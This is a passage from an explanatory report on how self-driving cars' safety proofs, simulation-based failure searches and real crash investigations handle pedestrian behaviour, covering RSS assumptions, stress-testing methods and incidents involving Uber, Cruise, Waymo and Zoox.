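The measurements better support the assumption that a pedestrian who stops brakes at 2 m/s² after half a second. In the walking and running tests, the children heard a signal at an unpredictable moment and had to freeze. The table compares how far they travelled after the signal with the distance the RSS values give for someone who holds the group's mean speed for half a second and then brakes.

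| Test and age | Measured mean (standard deviation) | Longest | RSS values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 6 | 0.63 (0.23) m | 1.23 m | 0.78 m |
| Walking, 9–10 | 0.47 (0.14) m | 0.78 m | 0.89 m |
| Running, 6 | 1.74 (0.43) m | 2.40 m | 3.11 m |
| Running, 9–10 | 1.85 (0.61) m | 2.85 m | 4.10 m |

The assumption is generous for runners but not for walking six-year-olds, about a quarter of whom needed 0.78 m or more to stop. RSS also allows for a pedestrian who speeds up during her response time, which raises its figures for the six-year-olds to 1.8 m when walking and 4.9 m when running.

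Tomasch and colleagues calculated braking rates over the whole distance after the signal, including the part a child covered before reacting. This makes the published rates look low beside a figure of 2 m/s², with averages of 0.91 to 1.57 m/s² for most age groups when walking. Calculated in the same way, the RSS values amount to only 0.68 m/s² at a six-year-old's walking pace.

An experiment by Tavana and colleagues, cited in the Graz paper, gives some support for the half-second response too. In it, 16 people followed a leader and stopped on command. They took 1.08 s in total, including 0.58 s to come to a stop, which leaves about half a second for reacting. The Graz paper also cites other work that found much longer average stopping times, of more than three seconds, for older people and children.

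These experiments measure how quickly people can stop when they are listening for a signal and have agreed to obey it. The woman with the phone had no signal, and a boy chasing a ball may see the car and keep running. TU Graz quotes one of the researchers, the traffic psychologist Bettina Schützhofer, as saying that, unlike adults, children up to a certain age cannot simply break off a movement they have started. A designer could therefore take a deceleration of 2 m/s² from these data with some confidence, but could still be wrong to assume that a child will brake.

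A child who tries to stop sometimes doesn't have enough room. If the boy behind the parked car first sees the approaching car as he emerges, he has only 0.8 m to stop, but a running six-year-old needs 1.74 m on average.

### Crossing in front of traffic

Pedestrians also differ in how much room they leave when they cross. In research by Tapiro and colleagues, which the Graz paper summarises, adults who crossed a road had an average of 5.7 s to spare before the next vehicle arrived. Children aged nine and ten had 2.7 s, and those aged seven and eight had 0.7 s. A car at 50 km/h covers less than 10 m in 0.7 s, so a car that kept its speed would pass uncomfortably close behind the younger children.

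Most speed measurements come from marked crossings or closed courses. *Modeling of Pedestrian Midblock Crossing Speed with Respect to Vehicle Gap Acceptance* observed hundreds of people crossing between junctions, and related each person's movement to the gap between them and the vehicle most likely to hit them. These pedestrians can't rely on a signal to stop traffic, so a maximum pedestrian speed derived from people on a zebra crossing may not apply to them.

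In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) studied what people do once they are in the road. They used recordings from Boston and Singapore of 137 adults crossing between junctions in front of an automated vehicle, and divided the crossings into 1,875 one-second steps. They fitted a model that uses the positions and speeds to predict whether a pedestrian will speed up or slow down in the next step.

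In the fitted model, pedestrians were more likely to speed up when the danger came from in front and to slow down when it came from behind. People who still had far to go also tended to speed up, possibly to spend less time in the road. Speeding up is often sensible, since a person halfway across a lane may be safer finishing than stopping in it. But RSS assumes that a pedestrian who has to respond will brake, so a car that relies on this assumption will mispredict her position a second later if she speeds up instead.

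The evidence is weak, though. The model predicted 58 per cent of the steps correctly, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "slow down". One-second steps are too long to test a response time of half a second. The sample contains only people who completed their crossing, so anyone who stepped back to the kerb is missing. Al-Haideri and Farooq also discarded steps in which a pedestrian changed direction by more than 80 degrees. That is a reasonable way to remove tracking errors, but it means the data can't be used to set a limit on how sharply people can turn, which RSS also needs.

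The German motoring association ADAC (2021) reports that 376 pedestrians died on Germany's roads in 2020, 220 of them while crossing the road. Of the 376, 15 were children and 211 were older people. In 2019, slightly more than half of pedestrian deaths happened at dusk or in the dark.

These totals do not separate people who stepped out suddenly, or from behind a parked car, from those who were in plain view for several seconds. Estimating how often RSS's assumption about hidden pedestrians fails would require that breakdown, as well as data on how often people step out without being hit. The ages still suggest that a limit on running speed addresses only a small part of the problem, because most of the older people who died were probably not sprinting. For them, it matters more whether the car's software allowed for them being in the road.

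### What a high percentile leaves out

A designer who has measured a range of pedestrian speeds might choose a limit that most people stay below. Accident investigators do something similar. When Vaughan does not know how fast a child ran, he uses the 15th and 85th percentile speeds for children of that age as reasonable lower and upper values (*What speed for a darting pedestrian??*, 1999). This gives a fair idea of what probably happened in a single crash, but a safety proof that used the 85th percentile as the maximum pedestrian speed would set it too low for 15 people in every hundred.

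The 99.9th percentile sounds much safer. In a normal distribution it lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so with the walking speeds given earlier the limit is

1.34 + 3.09 × 0.37 = 2.48 m/s,

or 8.9 km/h. One person in a thousand walks faster. If a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a day, its proof fails to cover about 1,000 of them every day.

Even that assumes the people near the cars are typical of all walkers. If they are crossing the road, their mean speed is closer to 1.58 m/s than 1.34 m/s. The last column of the table uses 1.58 m/s with the same standard deviation.

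| Percentile chosen as the limit | Limit | Failures per million walkers | Failures per million people crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th | 6.2 km/h | 150,000 | 349,000 |
| 99th | 7.9 km/h | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.9th | 8.9 km/h | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 99.9999th | 11.2 km/h | 1 | 20 |

A small shift in mean speed has a large effect far out in the tail. At the 99.9th percentile, raising the mean by less than a quarter of a metre per second makes failures seven times as common.

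The last row is also far too optimistic, because a normal curve fitted to walkers leaves out people who run. At least three quarters of the six-year-olds in Graz sprinted faster than 11.2 km/h. If one encounter in a thousand involved a child sprinting as they did, pedestrians would exceed the limit at least 750 times in a million encounters instead of once. The division of risk described earlier allowed only one serious impact in a million encounters for Krook and colleagues' whole car.

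Many of these failures would be harmless, such as when a jogger exceeds the limit while staying on the pavement, but they are a poor guide to the dangerous ones. Someone who runs towards the road is more likely both to exceed the limit and to be hit.

Using the highest recorded speed instead of a percentile, much as Söderlund and colleagues do for their reachable sets, doesn't solve the problem. If a designer has recorded n pedestrians and the next one comes from the same population, the chance that she is faster than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With 93 children, that is one in 94. To reduce it to one in a million, the designer would need to record about a million people in the kinds of places and at the times of day that the car will drive.

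### When pedestrians learn that the cars yield

All these calculations assume that people will keep behaving as they did when measured. Pedestrians wait at the kerb partly because a driver might not stop. If they learn that a certain kind of car always brakes for them, stepping out seems less risky, and more of them may do it. The assumption that people on the pavement stay there could then fail more often because the cars are careful, and the cars would still need the same distance to stop.

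The evidence on whether this is happening is mixed, and much of it comes from simulations and questionnaires. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, Dommes and colleagues put 30 younger and 30 older people in Versailles into a virtual street with both automated and ordinary cars. Participants set off later and took longer to cross in front of the automated cars. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, and judged the risk to be lower.

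Both findings may be right. People can be wary when they meet an unfamiliar machine and still say on a form that they believe it will stop. The wariness would probably fade first as people got used to the cars. If so, early trials would make pedestrians look more cautious than they will eventually be.

In the Versailles experiment, participants also accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car was approaching in the far lane. Under RSS, the yielding car would not be at fault if the other car hit someone. But data collected before automated cars were on the road would underestimate how often pedestrians walk into the far lane with little time to spare.

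A car's appearance can change pedestrians' behaviour as well. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asked 153 people how they would cross in front of a fully driverless car. Of these, 41 per cent said they would wait for the car to stop if it had no external display, compared with 30 per cent if it had a display to communicate with pedestrians. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and professional discussion boards, so the percentages may not apply to the general public. But if the difference is real, a manufacturer that adds a display to its cars can no longer rely on measurements made without one.

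In a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Joisten (2023) identified a gap in research on how pedestrians adapt to automated cars. Researchers would have to follow the same streets for years to fill it, because they cannot learn from a single encounter in a virtual-reality headset how people behave after a hundred encounters. Until then, a designer who bases a limit on data from ordinary traffic should allow for more people stepping out than the data show, and keep checking the limit after the cars are on the road.

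## Simulation and track tests that search for failures

The counterexamples so far came from reading the rules and calculating the collisions by hand. Falsification automates the search for counterexamples, which are scenarios where a system breaks its safety requirement. The search usually runs in a simulator and can test the car's complete software, including the parts that no proof covers.

### How the search works

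An engineer describes a scene in which a few numbers can vary, such as a pedestrian's start time and walking speed. The engineer also writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, eventually or during a given interval. After each simulated run, the software calculates a robustness score, which measures by how much the run met the requirement (a positive score) or broke it (a negative score). A search algorithm then picks new values that are likely to lower the score, and the process repeats until the score falls below zero or time runs out. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the problem in this form and uses a language model as the search algorithm.

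Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 m from where a woman will cross. Its path is 2 m wide and starts 1 m from the kerb. The car ignores her until she steps off the kerb, and half a second later it brakes at 8 m/s². The requirement is that the car stays more than 1 m from her whenever she is in the path ahead of it. The score is the smallest such gap minus 1 m. The search varies her speed and the moment she steps off.

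| When she steps off | Her speed | Closest the car comes while she is in its path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.4 m/s | 17.1 m | 16.1 |
| 2.0 s | 1.4 m/s | 3.3 m | 2.3 |
| 2.5 s | 2.8 m/s | 1.7 m | 0.7 |
| 2.5 s | 1.4 m/s | Hits her at 28 km/h | −1.0 |

The score drops sharply between the first two runs, so the search tries a later start. In the third run the woman runs and just gets across. At walking pace she doesn't, and the front of the car hits her for any start between about 2.2 and 2.9 s.

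The wording of the requirement limits what the search can find. If the pedestrian steps off at 3.0 s, the front of the car has already passed when she reaches its path, and she walks into its side. This run meets the requirement because she was never ahead of the car.

Engineers can also derive the score from a proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) formalised the RSS rules for following and oncoming cars and used monitors derived from that model to measure how safety-critical a simulated test was. The model contains no pedestrians. A search guided by such a score would look for cars that come close to breaking RSS, so it could also miss a car that drives recklessly while staying well within the rules.

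### From the simulator to the GoMentum track

A failure in simulation might be caused by the simulator itself. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) investigated this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the copy and in a real car on the track.

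In their scene, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and then walks on. The search varied three numbers: the delay before she set off (7 to 15 s), the distance she walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 s). The car's centre always had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre. Since the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m, this required a gap of only 40 cm in front of the car but about 1.5 m beside it.

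About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two that had failed (F), three that had passed but were close to failures (M), and two that had passed and were surrounded only by safe cases (S). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Smallest distance in each track run | Runs that broke the requirement |
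|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

Six of the 23 runs broke the requirement. Five of the six were among the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation, and one was among the other fifteen. In one run of F1, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit the dummy. The failed run of M3 was a very near miss. Fremont and colleagues sorted the remaining violations by eye into near-collisions and misses with a larger margin.

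The simulator was therefore good at choosing which cases to try, but it predicted distances poorly. Fremont and colleagues measured the gap by simulating four track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. At their worst points, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines errors in position (in metres) and timing (in seconds). Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from each other, by 1 to 4, because the driving software did not always behave the same way on identical tests. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

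They traced the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other runs, the planning software switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the sixth, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it treated moving forward as safe. This prediction was also a behavioural assumption, although the software generated it during the run instead of taking it from a designer.

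The Apollo version dates from January 2019, so these faults are weak evidence about cars on the road now. Track testing is also slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for around 25 runs, and they had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

### Looking for the most likely failure

If a search can make pedestrians do anything, it can always produce a collision by having one step in front of the car at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure, which requires a model of how probable each movement is. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) brought the method from aircraft collision avoidance to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

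The search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors at each time step. Each step adds a small penalty, which grows the further these choices are from average behaviour. In the pedestrian model, people on average walk straight on at a steady speed. A run that ends without a collision incurs a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. A learning algorithm that minimises the total penalty therefore looks first for a collision and then for a less unusual way to reach it.

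Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving program that approaches a crosswalk at up to 40 km/h, brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road, and ignores people who are not in the road. In one scene, a pedestrian who started 4 m from the centre of the car's lane could be hit with almost no change in her pace or direction. They blamed the car, because it did not react to her until she was in the crosswalk, and recommended that it watch people beyond the kerb. On a road where cars have priority, however, RSS permits a car to drive as if people on the pavement will stay there.

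In the other two scenes, the pedestrian who was hit had turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues considered these collisions useless to a designer and proposed that future searches count only collisions the car was responsible for.

A search normally returns a long list of accelerations and sensor errors, which is hard to learn from. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) instead searched for a short description of pedestrian behaviour that leads to a collision. They started with 1,000 random statements in temporal logic and, over 30 generations, kept those that produced likely collisions, then combined and altered them.

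In their crosswalk experiment, the car starts 35 m away at 42 km/h, and the pedestrian starts 4 m from the centre of the car's lane, walking at 1.5 m/s. The car should stop before the crosswalk. The best statement gave the pedestrian a constant acceleration of 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other. All 500 trials that followed it ended in a collision. Importance sampling, a standard method that makes unusual behaviour more frequent, produced collisions in 13 per cent of trials.

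Accelerations this small change her speed by less than 0.1 m/s in three seconds, so she walks across the road at a nearly steady pace and reaches the car just as it passes. When Corso and Kochenderfer made large sensor errors more likely, the best statement also included an error of 0.26 m/s in the car's measurement of her speed. That statement again produced a collision in every trial, while importance sampling produced one in 8 per cent of trials.

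### Discarding collisions that are the pedestrian's fault

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* implemented Koren and colleagues' proposal, using RSS to determine blame. A collision counted only if the car had responded improperly under RSS for more than a set fraction of the run. The researchers trained one search with this filter and one without it, and sampled 1,000 runs from each.

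Without the filter, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. In one, it slowed down as a pedestrian approached, and she walked into its side. With the filter, every collision involved some improper driving by the car, and in most of them it drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The second collision is more useful to an engineer looking for software faults, so the filter works as intended.

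But the filter also hides reckless driving by compliant cars. The researchers note that RSS classes an action as improper only when a collision is already imminent, so the car's speed before then doesn't affect the filter. In the start-time search example, the woman who is hit steps into the road when the car is 15 m away. On a road where cars have priority, she is at fault under RSS because 15 m is less than the safe distance. A car whose brakes and sensors work as assumed can stop for anyone who steps out beyond the safe distance. A filtered search would therefore find no failures at 50 km/h or 80 km/h, however many children were standing on the pavement.

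The same researchers also rewarded the search for finding collisions and near-collisions unlike its earlier ones. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary search found 25 failures, and a pedestrian caused all of them. With the reward for variety, pedestrians caused 15, the leading car caused 4, and the other 6 involved the two cars coming too close together. The added reward exposed faults in the driving program without discarding the other cases.

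A newer kind of filter uses a reference driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay each collision with the other vehicle's movements unchanged, but let a model of a careful driver control the tested car's braking. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the collision to the tested car. For collisions generated from urban driving data, they attributed 88.7 per cent to the car using their main model, 79.7 per cent using a Japanese model and 97.1 per cent using RSS. All three models avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and all three failed to avoid 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, the attribution depends on which model the tester uses.

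Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles and write that pedestrians will need different rules of responsibility. Their reference drivers differ mainly in how soon and how hard they brake, and those differences would not be enough to judge the case of the woman at the kerb. A reference driver doing 50 km/h would hit her too, so the filter would not count the collision as the car's fault. A reference driver who had slowed to 30 km/h because she was there would stop almost 7 m short of her. To catch reckless driving, the filter would need a reference driver who chooses a careful speed before anyone steps into the road, and someone would have to decide what that speed is.

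### The simulated pedestrian

A search can find only the collisions its simulated pedestrian can cause. At GoMentum the pedestrian never exceeded 1 m/s, slower than most people walk. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) limits an attacking pedestrian to an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a speed of 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h). The average seven-year-old in the Graz measurements exceeded both limits when sprinting. A car could therefore pass this search and still hit a child who ran out that fast.

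Wider limits create the opposite problem, because the search then finds collisions with pedestrians who behave as no real pedestrian would. Models that learn pedestrian behaviour might avoid this, depending on what they are trained on. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) argues that models trained only in simulation produce varied scenes but do not capture how real drivers and pedestrians avoid each other.

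Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, show how much the choice of pedestrian matters. They simulated a car approaching a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, using two driving programs and two kinds of pedestrian. The scripted pedestrian built into the CARLA simulator walks to a destination without judging when to cross. The other pedestrian is controlled by a cognitive model that imitates human perception, decisions and movement, and varies from person to person. The scripted pedestrian had several collisions, while the human-like one had none with either driving program.

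Wang and colleagues then created 100 human-like pedestrians and searched for the most dangerous timing for each. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the car and the pedestrian passed the point where their paths cross less than 1.5 s apart. Only eight of the 100 pedestrians ever had an unsafe encounter, and even for those eight, repeating the same timing did not always produce one.

The choice also affects the car if engineers use the failures to improve it. Wang and colleagues used different sets of simulated pedestrians to tune the distance at which the car starts emergency braking, then tested each version on the 100 human-like pedestrians.

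| Pedestrians used for tuning | Smallest time gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like, dangerous cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Human-like, random cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Scripted jaywalker who dashes, freezes and turns back | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning against the jaywalker made the car safe but jerky and slower, while tuning against random human-like pedestrians left some unsafe encounters. The comparison favours tuning against the dangerous human-like cases, because the test set included the same cases. The scene contained only one car and one pedestrian, in full view of each other, so a search with this model might fail to detect that a car passes parked vans too fast.

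Industry has been slow to adopt some of these methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, found that practitioners were not using simulated pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning to cause collisions, although they thought these would be useful for enriching their tests.

### When the search finds nothing

Unlike a proof, which covers every behaviour its assumptions allow, a search covers only the runs it tried. At GoMentum, the two safest cases produced no violations in five runs on the track. Even if each run had an independent 45 per cent chance of a violation, all five would be clean about one time in 20.

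More runs strengthen the evidence of safety, but slowly. After n randomly drawn runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Krook and colleagues derived a limit of one serious impact in a million encounters for their example, and an engineer would need about three million failure-free runs to support it. The simulated pedestrians would also have to step out as often, as fast and as close to the car as real ones do. Falsification doesn't provide this bound, because it chooses runs to find failures instead of drawing them at random.

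## Crashes between driverless cars and pedestrians

There is no public evidence that any car in the crashes below ran a planner with a formal safety proof, so these crashes cannot confirm or refute a theorem. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies instead on a safety case supported by test methods and results. But all driving software makes assumptions about pedestrians, even if nobody has written them down, and the official investigations describe what happened when those assumptions were wrong.

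A crash can start with a perception error, where the car misses a person or mistakes her for something else, or a prediction error, where the software is wrong about where she will go. The car may also be going too fast before any danger appears, or react badly once it does.

### Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg's death was the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

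The times below come from the investigation, as Bus & Motorcoach News, Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported them.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | It changed its classification of her several times, but never settled on a pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
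| A moment later | It classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 1.2 s | It recognised an emergency, with the car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | It alerted the safety driver that the car was slowing down |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early, but each time the software reclassified her, it reset the record of her movement. It therefore kept treating her as an object that had just appeared and could not determine that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

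The best-known finding is that the system's predictions did not allow for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so the design in effect assumed that people cross only where they are supposed to. Herzberg did nothing extreme. At a normal walking pace, she would have covered nearly 8 m in those 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes, so she was probably in the road the whole time.

The car's speed mattered much less. It was travelling at 40 mph and was about 100 m away when it detected her. With a half-second response and comfortable braking at 4 m/s², it would have needed only 49 m to stop.

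Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, and the car slowed only gradually. According to the Associated Press report in IEN's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019), the designers had not designed it to brake hard to lessen the severity of an unavoidable crash. Braking at 8 m/s², half a second after the emergency was recognised, would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph.

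The safety driver was supposed to catch such failures, but she was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

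Herzberg was well beyond the safe distance when the system detected her, so a car that complied with RSS and had working perception would have stopped, even if it had priority. The crash is therefore not a counterexample to RSS. It more closely resembles the case of the faulty controller that Selvaraj and colleagues described, because the software did not account for a behaviour that the car had ample room to deal with.

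### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then set off again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

Most public information about the software comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The investigation had two parts, a report on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) based his *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* on both.

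Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. That collision happened in the next lane, one car length ahead, and Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it. The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. This first impact, which resembles Hasuo's comet, violated an assumption that hardly any designer would think to question, that a pedestrian enters the lane under her own power.

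Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists perception errors after the impact about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position. The software classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of a mapping error, according to CarExpert, which adds that the error was not a leading cause.

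Pulling over would have been reasonable after a different kind of crash, because it clears the road for other traffic and is safe if nobody is in front of the car or under it. But this car had just hit a pedestrian and its software had lost track of her, so the software had no reliable evidence that those areas were clear.

A proof that a car causes no collisions would not help here, because it covers only events up to the first impact, which the other driver caused. The passive safety property defined by Mitsch and colleagues would be more useful, since it requires a robot to be stationary whenever its distance from any obstacle is zero. A car meeting this requirement would have remained stopped, but only if its sensors had still located the woman underneath it.

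The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The suspension was therefore a response to the company's lack of candour as well as to its software.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

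At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The main source is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that the agency may revise.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed "at a rapid pace" through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 m) after leaving a stretch with a limit of 15 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

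Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to police, the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

Waymo says its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h) (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). The NTSB confirms the approach speed but doesn't give the impact speed.

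If Waymo's account is right, neither the car's perception nor its response failed once the girl was visible. The car also behaved far better after the impact than the Cruise taxi had. It stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote assistant called the emergency services and directed it to the kerb.

The main objection from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, concerns how fast the car should have been going before the child appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* he argues that Waymo's model measures only how a driver reacts once the child is in view. He says the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who would take extra care among double-parked vehicles and children at drop-off time. He adds that a child emerging from between vehicles there is "not an exotic, unexpected event".

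Waymo's figures support him. When a car brakes at a steady rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, enough to stop a car travelling at up to 15.9 mph. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same place would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. It would also have had slightly more room to brake, because it would have covered less ground while reacting. The margin is small and Waymo's speeds are rounded, but driving about 2 mph slower could have prevented the contact.

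By the same approach, assuming braking at 8 m/s², the car would have had to start braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the human in Waymo's model to hit the pedestrian at 6 mph instead of 14. If the car took half a second to react, the human could also have avoided her by approaching at 13 mph. Driving 100 m at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about four seconds longer.

The car's speed of 17 mph was already well below the limit. This may reflect some caution about the school, or the car may have been accelerating out of the turn; the preliminary account doesn't show which. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

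The crash violated the assumption in version 6 of the RSS paper that a hidden pedestrian will not come out into the car's path. It is not known whether Waymo's software makes this assumption. Under the speed comparison in an earlier version of RSS, the car would have been responsible, because even if it had braked the whole time the girl was in view, it would have averaged about 18 km/h, faster than any of the nine- and ten-year-olds sprinted in Graz. Under version 6, the girl's run would have been considered unreasonable, and the car could have been travelling at 25 mph without being to blame.

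NHTSA opened its investigation with the *ODI Resume* (2026), which says the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA is also examining how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in early September 2026, with no probable cause determined, and neither agency appears to have published its conclusions since.

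### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi hit the door of a parked car as its driver opened it, possibly causing a minor hand injury. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman replied that a careful driver might have slowed down or moved over after seeing that someone had just parked on a busy shopping street. His argument is again about speed and position beforehand, and he concedes that nobody outside the company can tell whether it applies without the video.

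Waymo's school bus violations concern children more directly, though the company states that none involved a collision. By January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued after Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles over the issue, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

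A driver who stops for a school bus does not need to predict what each child will do. Drivers are required to wait because children may run across the road, so failing to stop endangers the children who do.

Some reports of injured pedestrians involve no mistake by the driverless car. In Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, a passenger car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then struck a Waymo robotaxi. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. A raw count of such reports would include this one even though the robotaxi never touched the pedestrian.

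### How often driverless cars injure pedestrians

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, whoever was at fault. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas. That is one per 39 million miles for Waymo and an estimated one per 2.9 million for human drivers.

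Seven is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14, or 84 to 97 per cent fewer crashes than the human estimate, if that estimate is exact.

The estimate for human drivers is uncertain. Waymo starts from police records, adjusts them for where its cars drive, and assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the estimate would fall from 93 to about 63, but the reduction would still be 89 per cent. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The reduction would be smaller in a comparison with only alert, sober drivers, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

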